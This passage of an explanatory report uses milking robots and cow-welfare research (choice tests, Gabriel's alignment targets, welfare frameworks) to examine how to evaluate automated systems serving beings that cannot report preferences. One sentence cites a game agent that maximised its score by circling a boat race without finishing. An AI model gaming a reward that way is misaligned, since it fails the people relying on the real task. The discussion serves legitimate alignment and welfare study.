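# Measuring whether automated systems serve stakeholders who cannot report their own preferences

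## Milking robots and the problem of stakeholders who cannot answer

Some automated systems act on beings who cannot say whether the system serves them well. Farm animals are the largest such group, and others include infants and patients who have lost speech. The usual ways of evaluating an automated system fail for these groups because they depend on people who can respond. Developers of AI chatbots, for instance, show raters two answers and ask which is better, track which features users return to, and read complaints. A cow in a milking stall cannot compare two answers or switch to another system.

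A cow cannot say how well a machine serves her, so an evaluator has to rely on the choices she makes, the state of her body, and reports from the people around her. Such evidence is plentiful for automatic milking systems, or milking robots. Each is a stall with a robotic arm that identifies a cow, checks whether she is due for milking, and milks her without a person present. Farmers have used these robots since the 1990s, and researchers have studied them for about as long.

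### How the robot milks a cow

The robot stands in or near the barn where the cows live, runs day and night, and admits one cow at a time. Any unforced entry counts as a voluntary visit, even if feed drew the cow in. An electronic tag on her neck, leg or ear identifies her, and software checks whether she has what DairyNZ, the New Zealand dairy farmers' organisation, calls milking permission. This permission depends on a milking frequency set in advance for each cow, according to the government report *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States* (McFadden and Raff, 2026). For example, if the farmer has chosen a gap of eight hours and a cow returns after three, the front gate opens and she leaves unmilked.

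The rule exists partly because stall time is scarce. According to DairyNZ, one stall on a grazing farm handles about 130 to 150 milkings a day, and a well-used stall serves 80 to 90 cows, so each cow is milked fewer than two times a day on average. Each milking has a fixed set-up time, so the farm gains by letting more milk build up between visits, up to the point where the cow's total yield starts to fall.

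If the cow is due, the robot drops a portion of concentrate, an energy-rich feed, into a trough in front of her. It washes her teats with water or disinfectant, which removes manure and stimulates the reflex that releases milk. Lasers, cameras or ultrasound locate the teats, and the arm attaches four cups one after another. An udder has four separate glands, which farmers call quarters, each with its own teat. The robot measures the milk flow from each quarter and removes its cup when the flow runs low, so an emptied quarter does not stay under suction while the others finish.

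During milking, sensors record the milk's volume, temperature, colour and electrical conductivity. An unusual conductivity reading can point to mastitis, an inflammation of the udder usually caused by infection. Some robots also estimate the somatic cell count, the number of body cells per millilitre of milk. Most of these are immune cells, and a count above 200,000 suggests an udder infection. Once the last cup is off, the robot applies iodine to the teats and opens the gate.

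People still do much of the work. The system messages the farmer's phone when something breaks, and it lists the cows that are overdue for milking. Someone then has to bring in these cows, known as fetch cows. A cow's absence can be a symptom of a health problem. Cutress points out in *Robotic milking and cattle welfare* that cows visit the robot less often when they suffer from lameness, an abnormal gait that is usually a sign of pain in the foot or leg.

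*Bovine and human becomings in histories of dairy technologies* (Holloway and Bear, 2017) describes a different routine for parlour herds. Two or three times a day, at hours the farmer sets, workers round up the whole herd and hold it in a yard outside the milking room. The cows enter in groups. A worker cleans each udder, checks a little milk by eye, attaches the cups and lets the group go when milking ends, so every cow passes a person at least twice a day. The worker can also wipe a dirty teat a second time, whereas a dairy consultant told Holloway and Bear that the robots of the early 2010s ran one fixed cleaning routine however dirty the teat was. In Cutress's summary, robot herds that can visit at will average 2.5 to 2.8 visits per cow per day, compared with two milkings in a conventional parlour. The gap between that average and the New Zealand figure shows that visit frequency depends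 heavily on the farm as well as the machine.

### Origin and spread

Automatic milking began at a farming school in the Dutch village of Oenkerk, where two teachers and their students first milked a cow by machine control in 1983. *Vallen en opstaan* (Rijnsburger, 2020), a trade-press history, traces the idea from there to the first robot on the market, which the firms Manus and Prolion jointly produced in 1992. Lely, now the market leader, showed a prototype the same year and began selling robots in 1995. The early machines often failed to find the teats. Mechanics had little experience with them, faults took a long time to trace, and cows went unmilked in the meantime.

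Researchers had already tried the principle without a robot. A Dutch scientist told Holloway and Bear that in the 1980s the team added a milking machine to a feeding station and had agricultural students stand by around the clock to attach the cups whenever a cow came to eat.

Estimates of the number of milking robots in use vary widely. Feenstra (2022), in *Dertig jaar melkrobot*, gives about 80,000 worldwide, up from 800 in 2000, according to Lely and its main rival DeLaval. Cogato, Brščić and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Tendencies of Automatic Milking Systems (AMS)*, cite a makers' estimate of 50,000 for 2020. Goldsmith, in *Introduction to the Understanding Automatic Milking Systems Article Series*, puts the 2022 total at only 35,000, but McFadden and Raff give nearly the same number for 2017, so it is probably an old count that is still being repeated. The higher figure also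 fits the makers' separate sales numbers better. Feenstra's article attributes some 20,000 robots in total, and less than a fifth of the market, to the smaller brands.

National records are more reliable. In January 2026, robots milked 697 of the 1,796 Danish herds counted by SEGES (2026), a Danish agricultural research centre. That is 39% of the herds and 33% of the cows. The share of cows is well below the forecast in Cogato and colleagues that robots would milk half of north-western Europe's cows by 2025. About one in three Dutch dairy farms had robots in 2023, according to figures in Melkvee's *Robot populairst bij nieuwbouw of renovatie*, and about one in ten British dairy farms has them, according to Cutress. In the United States, only 3% of dairy farms used stall robots in 2021, and those farms produced 6% of the country's milk.

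### Who can complain

Farmers can complain, and have done so to some effect. Many of Prolion's customers removed their robots and went back to a parlour or bought another brand, and the company's sales arm went bankrupt in 2002. Later, when farmers struggled with what Feenstra calls stranglehold maintenance contracts, the Dutch farmers' organisation LTO raised this with the equipment suppliers' trade body. Lely says that it took the criticism seriously and that the terms are now more balanced. It also now calls the contract a maintenance "agreement". The makers have sales staff, lawyers and a trade body to speak for them.

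Workers can also say what they want, but they have less influence. McFadden and Raff note that hired immigrant workers do virtually all the milking on American farms with more than 350 cows. A robot may eliminate their jobs before anyone asks what they think of it. Consumers can buy other milk, and Cutress sees growing public interest in how farmers treat their animals, but shoppers can act on that interest only if they know how the herd lives.

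The cow has no such channel, but she can kick, balk at the gate or stay away. When a farmer returns a robot, the maker loses a sale and has a reason to change the design, but when a cow rejects one, the farm usually replaces the cow. A cow that stays away becomes a fetch cow, and some of the farmers Holloway and Bear interviewed called such cows "lazy". Some cows never adapt and need constant fetching, and Cutress reports that this often leads farmers to cull otherwise healthy animals.

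### Freedom or labour saving

Manufacturers say the robot gives cows more freedom. Lely's sales manager Marcel Hendriks told Feenstra that the company thinks from the cow's point of view, and that the cow decides for herself when to eat, drink, lie down or give milk. A representative of an unnamed manufacturer told Holloway and Bear that "the cow takes control of her own destiny". Several farmers agreed, and described their herds as calmer than before.

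Critics answer that the robot exists to save labour and raise yield, and that "freedom" is a flattering name for the result. They have good evidence about the robot's purpose. McFadden and Raff name reduced labour as the main benefit, ahead of animal welfare. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, American farms with 150 to 499 cows that used robots spent $1.17 on paid labour per hundredweight (about 45 kilograms) of milk in 2021, compared with $2.10 on other farms of that size. The evidence on yield is weaker. Cogato and colleagues found some studies with increases of 2 to 12% and others with none.

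Holloway and Bear argue that a cow may become subject to the robot's control rather than gain a freedom she previously lacked. The farmer sets the rules of access, the robot logs each cow's performance, and people step in when she falls below the norm. They studied 20 British farms, half of them with robots, through interviews and observation. This provides good evidence of how people talk about and manage cows, but much weaker evidence of how the cows fare.

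Williams's short review, *Welfare Implications for Dairy Cattle of Modern Technological Advances* (2019), sets out both positions. In this account, engineers first tried robots in ordinary parlours, moved them into the barn when that failed, and then had to add feed because the need for milking did not bring the cows in. Williams remarks that the system was perhaps "not quite as focussed on cow welfare as had first been thought". The Dutch scientist's memory of the feeding-station trial suggests a different order of events, in which the cow's own movements were central from early on. Settling the history would not decide the dispute, because a machine can suit or harm the cow whether farmers bought it to save wages or engineers designed it around her habits.

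The recent practice of batch milking separates the two claims. People bring groups of cows to the robots at fixed times, as they would to a parlour. Effektivt Landbrug's *18 robotter malker nu Andreas' 700 køer* describes a Danish farm that milks 700 cows this way with 18 robots, and DeLaval expects more medium-sized and large farms to follow. These buyers keep the labour saving but give up the voluntary visit, so for them, at least, the cow's choice was not what made the robot worth having.

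### Preference, interest, welfare and proxy report

Much of the disagreement comes from running together things that an evaluator has to measure separately.

A preference is what an individual chooses, or would choose, among given options. Piet van Beek, a Dutch farmer in Rijnsburger's history, kept a 1995 robot running beside newer ones, and some of the cows liked to use the old machine, though he could not say why. Those cows showed a preference between robots, but not whether they would want a robot at all if they had another way to relieve a full udder.

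An interest is what makes an individual's life go better or worse, whether or not the individual would choose it. A lame cow has an interest in treatment for her sore hoof, though she may well pull her leg away from the vet. Preferences and interests often coincide, but in this case a system that followed only the cow's choices would leave her hoof untreated.

Welfare is how well an animal's life is going for it, including its health, its feelings and its scope for normal behaviour. Williams takes a similar three-part account from the animal welfare scientist David Fraser. An animal can do well on one part and badly on another. Farms with milking robots often keep cows indoors all year, because cows in distant fields are less likely to come back for milking. A cow on such a farm might have a healthy udder and feet but little scope for normal behaviour because she never grazes, and we would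 still need to find out how she felt.

A proxy report is a statement about an individual's state or wishes made by someone else. A farmer who had paid for a milking robot gave Holloway and Bear a proxy report by saying that the cows were "just quieter, just chilled out and happy" after it arrived. Van Beek's remark about the old machine is also a proxy report, although it concerns a preference. The farmer may be right in both cases, but checking would require a record of where the cows went or some measure of how calm they were.

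The makers start from a preference (the cow chooses her milking time) and infer a gain in welfare. Williams makes the same inference when calling autonomy an important factor in cattle welfare. This inference needs its own evidence, since a cow might care a great deal about when she is milked, or hardly at all.

### What carries over to AI

Milking robots are hard to evaluate for the same reasons as many AI systems. A robot acts on one cow at a time, using data about that cow, with no person present. The buyer is the farmer rather than the cow, and the seller describes the robot as good for both. Unlike newer systems, it has been studied for decades and has a comparator (an alternative to judge it against), because most dairy farms still milk in other ways. Evaluators can learn from this record which kinds of evidence held up and which were misleading, regardless of what AI should be aligned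 to.

Unlike a general-purpose AI model, a milking robot mostly follows fixed rules that the farmer sets. Anyone who wants to know why it turned a cow away at noon can look up her milking interval. A general-purpose model has no such list of settings, and it meets situations that nobody planned for, so an evaluator has to test what it does. The robot most resembles such a model in its sensing. Earlier robots flagged odd readings, such as a warm quarter with discoloured milk, and left the farmer to work out the cause. By 2022, Hendriks told Feenstra, algorithms trained on accumulated robot data could make the diagnosis themselves. Someone would have to examine the cow to find a wrong diagnosis, because it would not show up in the settings.

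## Deciding whose interests count and what would serve them

Even years of good data on a milking robot cannot settle what counts as success. Someone has to decide whose interests count, what it means for a cow to fare well, whether to judge the herd or each cow, and what to compare the robot with. It is safest to decide before anyone has seen results, when nobody knows which choices would favour the robot.

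### Whether animals count at all

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with chosen goals or values. Tse, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Alignment* that proposals in the field largely disregard non-human animals because they try to make systems follow human intentions, preferences or values. They hold that we should prevent harm to animals when this does not involve significant costs, and conclude that developers have strong reasons to give AI systems at least a basic level of concern for animal welfare. People can accept the moral premise without believing that a cow matters as much as a person, but they may disagree about which costs are significant. A farmer and an animal advocate, for example, may have different views on how much milk is worth losing for a cow's comfort.

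The complaint that animal welfare is neglected mostly holds. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a study of training language models to associate a helpful assistant with compassion for animals, notes that animal welfare gets little attention in the first stage of training and even less in the later stages that shape a model's behaviour. One exception is *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes weighing human prosperity against the flourishing of animals, using structured frameworks to judge the animals' physical and mental state.

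Some people have also proposed lobbying AI companies to include non-human welfare in their model specifications, the documents that set out how a company wants its models to behave. The LessWrong essay *Which types of AI alignment research are most likely to be...* supports the idea because it looks achievable and might get company staff to think about animals, but its author, who is not a safety researcher, doubts that such documents will ever influence a highly capable system's actual goals. Even if they do, a specification records only what the company intends, so someone still has to test whether the model acts on it.

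### Six alignment targets, tried on a cow

Once we decide that the cow counts, we still have to decide what a system should do for her. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel mainly had one person and one AI system in mind, and several of the six are hard to apply to a cow.

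A system aligned with instructions does what someone tells it to do. Gabriel warns that it may do so too literally, like the game-playing agent that learned to maximise its score in a boat race by going round in circles without ever finishing. A cow gives no instructions, so the milking robot follows the farmer's. It turns away a cow that returns before her set interval is up, even if she has come back because her udder hurts.

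Aligning the system with the farmer's expressed intentions would help in that case. The farmer set the interval to save stall time and presumably did not mean to leave a sore cow unexamined, so a system that understood the purpose could let the cow in or alert someone. But this would protect the cow only as far as the farmer's aims include her comfort.

With revealed preferences, the cow herself finally supplies the evidence, because the system infers what she wants from what she does. Gabriel raises several problems with this approach, and most of them apply in the barn:

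- Many different goals fit the same behaviour. A cow that enters the robot at noon may want feed, relief from a full udder, or a few minutes away from a cow that bullies her.
- Individuals can prefer things that harm them. Verdon and Beggs, in *A narrative review of factors affecting the welfare of dairy cows*, describe how a large amount of starchy concentrate, eaten quickly, makes the contents of a cow's rumen (her first stomach) acidic. This can cause pain and diarrhoea, and a severe case can kill her. Her appetite for concentrate does not show that more would be good for her.
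- Some preferences concern others. A dominant cow may prefer to keep a timid one away from the gate.
- Preferences adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have known little but misfortune may reconcile themselves to it. Likewise, a cow that has never been outside may show no interest in an open door.

The last problem is worse if the system shapes what the animal wants. Kramer and Bovenkerk (2024), in *Dairy farming technologies and the agency of cows*, discuss the view that breeding and milking robots partly form a cow's desires as well as her habits. If that is right, a robot could score well by satisfying preferences it helped create.

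Informed preferences are what an individual would want if she were rational and knew the facts. It is hard to say what a cow would want if she understood udder infection, since an animal with that understanding would no longer be much like a cow. A more modest, workable version lets her experience each option before she chooses, so that she at least knows what each is like. She would still miss consequences she cannot connect with her choice, such as an infection that appears days later. Gabriel adds that even a well-informed person may want something harmful.

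A system that aligns with interests does what is objectively best for the individual. This target suits a cow better than the others because it does not depend on her saying or choosing anything. Gabriel points out that people broadly agree on the core elements of human well-being, such as health, nutrition, shelter and social relationships, and a similar list for cows would probably attract little dispute. But the target does not settle every conflict. An extra milking for one cow makes another wait longer, and what is best for the cow may cost the farmer money.

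Gabriel's final option is to align the system with values, so that it does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel prefers this option, partly because moral principles can combine a user's directions with limits on harm and can cover the welfare of animals. A country could, for example, let farmers choose milking intervals, provided no cow went unmilked long enough to suffer. But cows take no part in choosing the principles. Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection, and those people might endorse principles that serve cows badly.

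For a cow, then, interests make the best standard, and her choices are evidence about them.

### Why choices cannot be the foundation

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives further reasons not to treat preferences as basic. It describes a standard formula for inferring what someone wants from her choices, in which the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)). Here U(c) is the option's expected value to the chooser, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option.

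Suppose a cow can enter either of two stalls and picks the left one 73% of the time. Under the formula, β times the difference in value between the stalls equals the natural logarithm of her odds (73 to 27), or about 1. Her choices fit a β of 1 and a difference of 1, but they also fit a β of 0.1 and a difference of 10. We cannot tell from her choices alone whether she has a mild preference that she follows fairly reliably or a strong one that she follows erratically. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, without further assumptions, the same choices fit an individual who consistently acts against her own preferences.

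Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a record of their choices leaves out why they made them. Similarly, whether a cow enters a milking robot because she is hungry or because her udder aches matters more to her welfare than the fact that she entered.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on those standards. Setting standards by role works for automated milking, since most people could agree that a good milking system causes no pain, detects illness and leaves no cow waiting for hours. The negotiation is harder because cows can't take part, so someone has to represent them.

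Driessen (2014), in *Animal Deliberation*, disputes the common assumption that animals have no voice. He followed farmers and technologists who spent several years adapting a robot to milk cows in the pasture, and he treats their repeated adjustments in response to the cows' behaviour as a kind of deliberation with the animals. The cows clearly influenced the design, but people still had to interpret what they did. Different observers might see a cow that held back as lazy, badly fed, stubborn or averse to pressure. The farmers were therefore giving a proxy report even when they were responding to something a cow had done.

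### Three accounts of welfare

An evaluator who judges a system by whether it serves a cow's interests needs an account of what is good for the cow. Fraser's view of welfare offers three candidates: health and functioning, feelings, and natural living, which for a cow means the chance to graze, spend time with other cows and otherwise behave as cows do.

These accounts can diverge even on a well-run farm. Verdon and Beggs give the example of body condition, a score for how much fat a cow carries. For optimal production, the industry body Dairy Australia recommends a score of 4.5 to 5.5 on an eight-point scale at calving, and a loss of no more than 0.6 points before mating. But under a guide by the welfare scientist David Mellor, a cow in middling condition that is getting thinner is probably moderately hungry. So a herd could meet its target for functioning while many of its cows felt hungry.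 Verdon and Beggs are not sure that the guide applies just after calving, when some weight loss is natural, so falling condition is a reason to check for hunger but doesn't prove it.

Mellor's Five Domains model combines the three accounts in one assessment. The first four domains are nutrition, physical environment, health and behavioural interactions, and the fifth is the feelings that result from them. An older list, the Five Freedoms, dates from a British government committee of 1965 and consists largely of things an animal should be free from, such as hunger, pain and fear. Verdon and Beggs report the criticisms that no animal can avoid every bad experience and that the list does not account for good ones. Under the Five Domains model, the aim is instead a life in which good experiences outweigh bad ones over time.

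Whether a milking robot serves cows can depend on which account of welfare is used. Suppose a farm moves 700 cows from pasture into a barn and replaces its milking parlour with robots. In very large pasture herds, cows can spend up to four hours away from the paddock at each milking, according to Verdon and Beggs, and their diet depends on how much grass has grown. In the barn, each cow gets a balanced ration and nobody herds her. The barn is better for her health and functioning if she avoids lameness and mastitis, but it is worse for natural living because she no longer grazes. Which is better for her feelings depends on whether she disliked the walking and waiting more than she misses the grass.

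The Five Domains model separates these effects more finely. Nutrition improves, while the behavioural interactions domain improves with less herding but worsens with the lack of grazing. Weighing the gains against the loss is a separate problem that the evaluator still has to solve.

### The Ethical Matrix and the cow's autonomy

Welfare is only one of the things that people argue about when they argue about milking robots. Mepham (2000), in *Role of food ethics in food policy*, sets out a grid called the Ethical Matrix for sorting such arguments. Its columns are three widely shared principles, and its rows are the groups that a technology affects. The user marks each cell according to whether the technology respects or infringes the principle for that group. A basic version looks like this:

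| Group | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Animal welfare | Behavioural freedom | Intrinsic value |
| Industry | Income and working conditions | Freedom of action | Fair trade rules |
| Citizens | Safe food and quality of life | Informed choice | Affordable food |
| Environment | Conservation | Biodiversity | Sustainability |

Mepham stresses that the matrix is not an ethical theory. It helps people see where they disagree, but they still have to work out which cells matter most.

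Kate Millar applied it to the milking robot, looking only at cows and mainly at their behavioural freedom. *Respect for animal autonomy in bioethical analysis* (2000) distinguishes three ways a farm can give cows access to the robot. Under free choice, a cow comes only if she wants to. Under rewarded access, feed or something else she likes draws her in. Under obligatory access, the farm leaves her no practical alternative, for instance by making her pass through the robot to reach her feed. Studies available at the time suggested that wanting to be milked was not the main reason cows came, so a working robot relied on reward or obligation. Millar treats the claim that cows come "voluntarily" as an example of the rhetoric that ethical analysis should identify.

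This usefully corrects the sales talk, though a reward does not in itself infringe autonomy. People work for pay and may still be glad of the job. Obligatory access is harder to defend, because a cow that must enter the robot to eat has little choice, even if nobody pushes her. Rewarded and obligatory access could produce the same number of visits, so an evaluator filling in the autonomy cell has to record the barn's layout as well as the visits.

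Millar and Mepham (2001), in *Bioethical analysis of biotechnologies*, later used the matrix to guide workshops and postal surveys in Britain. Consumers found the robot largely acceptable, with some caveats. Farmers accepted it with caution, but most rejected bovine somatotrophin, a hormone that raises milk yield. Only 19% of the consumers and 27% of the farmers replied, so the answers may not be typical. The method also has a gap, because farmers, consumers and retailers could say what they thought, but someone else had to fill in the cow's row. Millar and Mepham concede that the matrix can become a checklist if people use it superficially.

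### The herd or each cow

A herd's average milk yield or waiting time can look good even when the same few cows fare badly every day. Cows in pasture herds enter the parlour in a fairly constant order, so some regularly spend several hours longer away from the paddock than others. Verdon and Beggs cite research in which the cows milked first gave nearly 20% more milk than those milked last.

Another problem is that farms often cull the cows that never adapt to robots, which can raise the herd's average welfare score without making any cow better off. Suppose that in a herd of 60, 54 cows score 70 out of 100 for welfare and the six that cannot cope with the robot score 20. The average is 65, but it rises to 70 if the farmer culls those six. An evaluator can avoid mistaking this rise for an improvement in welfare by following every cow that was present when the robot arrived, including those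 that later left the herd, and by reporting the worst-off cows separately.

### A standard that changes with the machine

The robot may also change what people think a cow needs. Driessen and Heutinck studied this through interviews, farmers' meetings, a short course in dairy work, trade literature and web forums. They found that freedom for the individual cow became a stronger norm on Dutch farms after the robots came in. Farmers themselves came to value leaving the herd alone, and critics used the same norm when they complained that the robot was less liberating than its makers had promised. *Robotic milking technologies and renegotiating situated ethical relationships on UK dairy farms* (Holloway, Wilkinson and Bear, 2014) quotes an earlier paper by Driessen and Heutinck, which describes "good farming" as shifting from caring for animals towards letting them take good care of themselves.

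This is a strong reason to fix the standard in advance. If a machine helps to spread the norm on which it does best, a later assessment will tend to favour it. The parlour is rated lower for not letting cows choose their milking time, though few people seem to have objected to this before a machine offered that choice. Assessors may also stop counting things that the robot reduces, such as daily contact with a person who checks each udder. Interviews and forum posts cannot show how many farmers changed their minds, but a shift among some of them is enough to create this risk.

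However, a fixed standard can preserve old mistakes, and farmers may have learned something true about cows from working with robots. Driessen reports that farmers developed calmer and friendlier relations with their cows, who no longer associated the farmers with milking and being pushed around. The new norm also improved some barns, as farmers tended to replace early layouts that forced cows through the robot on the way to their feed with ones that gave them more choice about where to go. A checklist written before the robots might have missed that gain, just as the Five Freedoms missed good experiences. Driessen accepts that letting norms shift risks "losing ethical ground", but argues that contested words such as "freedom" and "exploitation" still help people make sense of what is changing.

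Evaluators can fix the standard for each comparison, date every revision, and rescore both the milking robot and its alternative whenever the standard changes. They should also apply any new criterion consistently. If a cow's freedom matters in milking, it also matters in grazing and in choosing her company, where many robot farms give her very little.

### What to compare the robot with

The right comparison depends on who is deciding. A farmer whose milking equipment has worn out wants to know whether a robot would be better than another parlour, while a shopper may wonder whether to buy milk at all.

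The milking robot gives a cow somewhat more freedom than an ordinary parlour in the same barn, because she has some say in when she is milked. Kramer and Bovenkerk accept this gain, but only in comparison with conventional milking. They make a similar point about video games for pigs, which arguably give a pig more freedom only if it has little else to do.

A better-run parlour reduces the robot's advantage. Verdon and Beggs suggest splitting large herds into several groups so that each spends less time off pasture. If waiting time grows in proportion to group size, four groups that come in separately would each wait about one hour instead of four. Some of the robot's apparent advantage over a crowded parlour therefore comes from the parlour's poor organisation. When a robot comes with a new barn, better floors and beds may also account for some of the improvement.

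An indoor robot is harder to justify if it means keeping cows off pasture. The campaign group Compassion in World Farming, summarising a report by the European Food Safety Authority, says that cows fare better on pasture and that those kept off it all year have more lameness and other health problems. But grazing also has risks. Verdon and Beggs list seasonal feed shortages, long walks and exposure to the weather, and cite a New Zealand study in which nearly a quarter of cows were thin at calving. Robots can also be used with grazing herds. Comparing an indoor robot farm with a grazing parlour farm mixes the effect of the machine with the effect of the housing. To isolate the effect of the milking method, an evaluator should compare robots and parlours on farms that all graze their cows or all keep them indoors.

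The verdict changes most when robots are compared with having no dairy farming. Holloway and colleagues observe that welfare researchers tend to take animal farming for granted and ask only how to improve conditions within it. Robots and parlours share much of what opponents of dairy farming object to, since in both systems people decide how a cow breeds, which cows she lives with and when she dies. Kramer and Bovenkerk expect little change on these matters soon and suggest that smaller improvements may be more realistic.

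Without dairy farming, most of today's dairy cows would never have existed, so their health and freedom can't be compared with what they would have had without it. Researchers can still use the Five Domains model to assess whether the good in a cow's life outweighs the bad. A robot might improve that balance, but the bad could still outweigh the good.

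## Choice tests, in which the animal answers by what it does

A cow may visit a milking robot for any of several motives, and the visit alone does not show which. In a choice test, researchers offer an animal two or more options and record which it takes. Because they control how the options differ, they can separate these motives.

The idea of testing farm animals this way goes back to the British committee of 1965 whose work led to the Five Freedoms. *Preference and Motivation Testing* (Fraser and Matthews, 1997) reports that the ethologist W. H. Thorpe wrote in an appendix to the committee's report that scientists might "ask" animals about their surroundings. The committee had condemned chicken wire as a floor for hen cages because it thought the birds' feet gripped it badly. When Hughes and Black later gave hens cages with a different floor in each half, the birds had no strong preferences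 but slightly favoured the chicken wire.

In one experiment in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, the biologist Marian Dawkins (1977) used a maze to let hens choose between five minutes in a battery cage and five minutes in an outdoor run. The hens tended to choose the run, though those from cages did so only once they were used to it.

### Running a choice test

The usual apparatus for cattle is a Y-maze, a passage that splits into two arms with a different option at the end of each. The cow has to learn what the options are before her choice can show a preference. *Dairy cow feeding space requirements assessed in a Y-maze choice test* (Rioja-Lang, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) examined how much trough space a low-ranking cow needs before she will eat beside a dominant one. The researchers first taught each cow that a bin of one colour held sweet concentrate pellets and a bin of another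 colour held a plainer mix of barley and soy, reversing the colours for half of the cows. A cow went on to the main test once she had picked the pellets in 8 out of 10 trials.

Cattle also form habits. A cow used to turning left will appear to prefer whatever is on the left, so researchers have to vary the sides. Rioja-Lang's team put the dominant cow in a randomly chosen arm each time. But if a cow has learned to expect a treatment in one arm, moving the treatment would confuse her, so half the herd should learn it on the left and half on the right.

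A cow in a Y-maze may keep choosing the same arm after her reason for choosing it has gone. Grandin, Odde and colleagues (1994), in *The Reluctance of Cattle to Change a Learned Choice*, concluded that earlier learned choices may affect later ones in these mazes. To limit this, Arnold, Ng and colleagues (2008), in *Avoidance of tape-recorded milking facility noise by dairy heifers*, mixed free choices with trials in which only one arm was open, so that each heifer kept experiencing both arms.

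Experimenters also need to control for hunger, especially when one option is feed. Rioja-Lang's cows all came to the maze between the morning milking and their next feed. Testing could continue until noon, so the last cow tested would have been hungrier than the first. The order should therefore change from day to day.

Trials also have to cover the conditions in which the animal will live. Early experiments on whether pigs prefer straw gave inconsistent results. Fraser and Matthews explain that pigs like straw for foraging, hardly care about it while using a feeder, and seek or avoid it as bedding depending on how warm they are. A single short test would have detected only one of these preferences.

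With 0.3 metres of trough per cow, 11 of the 12 low-ranking cows in Rioja-Lang's study mostly chose to eat plainer feed alone rather than better feed beside a dominant cow, and the twelfth split her choices evenly. With 0.75 metres, five mostly ate alone, five mostly ate beside the dominant cow and two split their choices evenly. Low-ranking cows will evidently give up better feed to avoid a dominant neighbour, although the dominant cow may have blocked some of them from the bin.

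### Telling a preference from luck

Suppose a cow with no preference chooses between two stalls 15 times. Each choice is like a coin toss, so all 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, possible sequences are equally likely. In 576 of them she picks the left stall at least 12 times, a chance of 1.76%. Counting equally lopsided results for the right stall doubles this to 3.52%, below the usual 5% threshold. For at least 11 choices out of 15, the figure is 11.8%. She therefore has to pick the same stall at least 12 times before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

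The calculation assumes that each choice is independent of the one before, so a cow that goes left out of habit could easily pass. It also covers only one cow. If 12 indifferent cows each made 15 choices, there would be about a 35% chance that at least one of them reached 12 by luck. An evaluator who singles out the cow that seems to have the strongest preference in a group therefore needs to test that cow again.

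Averages can also hide individual preferences. If half the cows always choose milking and the other half never do, the group average is 50%, the same as for a herd with no preference. Researchers should therefore report each animal's result separately. In *Calves are socially motivated*, for example, 8 of 10 calves pushed a heavier gate to reach another calf than to reach an empty pen, one did the opposite and one pushed equally for both. One calf also pushed more than twice as much weight as any other, so the researchers repeated the analysis without it and reached the same conclusion.

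### Running a motivation test

A choice test can show that a cow prefers one stall to another without showing how much she cares. *Using preference, motivation and aversion tests to ask scientific questions* (Kirkden and Pajor, 2006) treats the strength of a preference as a separate research question. A motivation test measures that strength by how hard an animal will work, or what it will put up with, to get something.

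Dawkins developed this approach in the 1980s. In one experiment, which Fraser and Matthews describe, hens went without food for zero, three or twelve hours and then chose between a cage with food and a cage with litter for dust-bathing. Hunger, the more familiar motivation, served as a scale for measuring their motivation to dust-bathe, which was about as strong as their motivation to eat after three hours without food.

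Dawkins also borrowed the economic idea of elasticity, the percentage fall in the amount taken divided by the percentage rise in price. If the price rises by 10% and an animal takes 2% less, the elasticity is 0.2 and demand is inelastic. If it takes 15% less, the elasticity is 1.5 and demand is elastic. In *From an animal's point of view* (1990), Dawkins argued that animals are very likely to suffer when they lack something for which their demand is inelastic.

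Matthews and Ladewig applied the idea to pigs that pressed a plate with their noses. As the number of presses required for food rose from 1 to 30, the pigs pressed more and kept their intake fairly constant. When the reward was contact with another pig, they did not press enough to make up for the same increase.

To test how hard cattle will work for something, researchers usually put it behind a weighted gate. They train each cow to open the gate while it is light, then add weight in steps, often once a day, until she fails a set number of times in a row. The heaviest weight she pushed is called her maximum price paid. Researchers should also test the same cow with something she is sure to want, such as fresh feed, and with an empty space, which shows how much she pushes out of curiosity or habit.

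In *Cows are highly motivated to access a grooming substrate*, McConnachie, Smid and colleagues (2018) tested how much ten cows wanted a mechanical brush by how hard they pushed to reach it. The cows pushed about as hard for the brush as for fresh feed, and less hard for the same space without the brush, although three of them also worked for the empty space.

Some cows kept trying to open the gate after they had failed the test, so they may have lacked the strength rather than the desire. A cow that reaches its physical limit for both feed and a brush will appear to value them equally, even if it wants one much more. Weights from different gates are not comparable, because the same load can be easier to push on one gate than another.

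### Whether cows want to be milked

The most direct evidence comes from four experiments in *Relative motivations of dairy-cows to be milked or fed in a Y-maze* (Prescott, Mottram and Webster, 1998). In an earlier conference abstract, *Relative motivations of dairy cows to attend a voluntary automatic milking system*, the same team suggested two reasons a cow might want milking. Her swollen udder might be uncomfortable, or an urge to suckle a calf might carry over to the machine. Discomfort should matter more in cows that give more milk, so comparing high and low yielders could help tell these motives apart.

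In the first two experiments, six high-yielding cows (averaging 33.9 litres a day) and six low-yielding cows (13.8 litres) could choose in a Y-maze whether to be milked. They had five opportunities a day, 3.5 hours apart, and the researchers analysed the last three days of each part. In the third experiment, six high-yielding cows chose between milking and 0.33 kilograms of concentrate. In the fourth, six high-yielding and six low-yielding cows could visit a milking robot for 15 hours a day, first without feed and then with it. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest values for individual cows.

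| Experiment | High yielders | Low yielders |
|---|---|---|
| Milking or no milking, five choices a day | 3.3 milkings a day (0 to 5) | 2.1 milkings a day (0 to 4) |
| Milking or feed | Feed every time | None took part |
| Robot without feed | 1.2 milkings a day (0 to 4.1) | 0.8 milkings a day (0 to 3.6) |
| Robot with feed | 4.0 milkings a day (0.3 to 6.6) | 1.6 milkings a day (0 to 5.6) |

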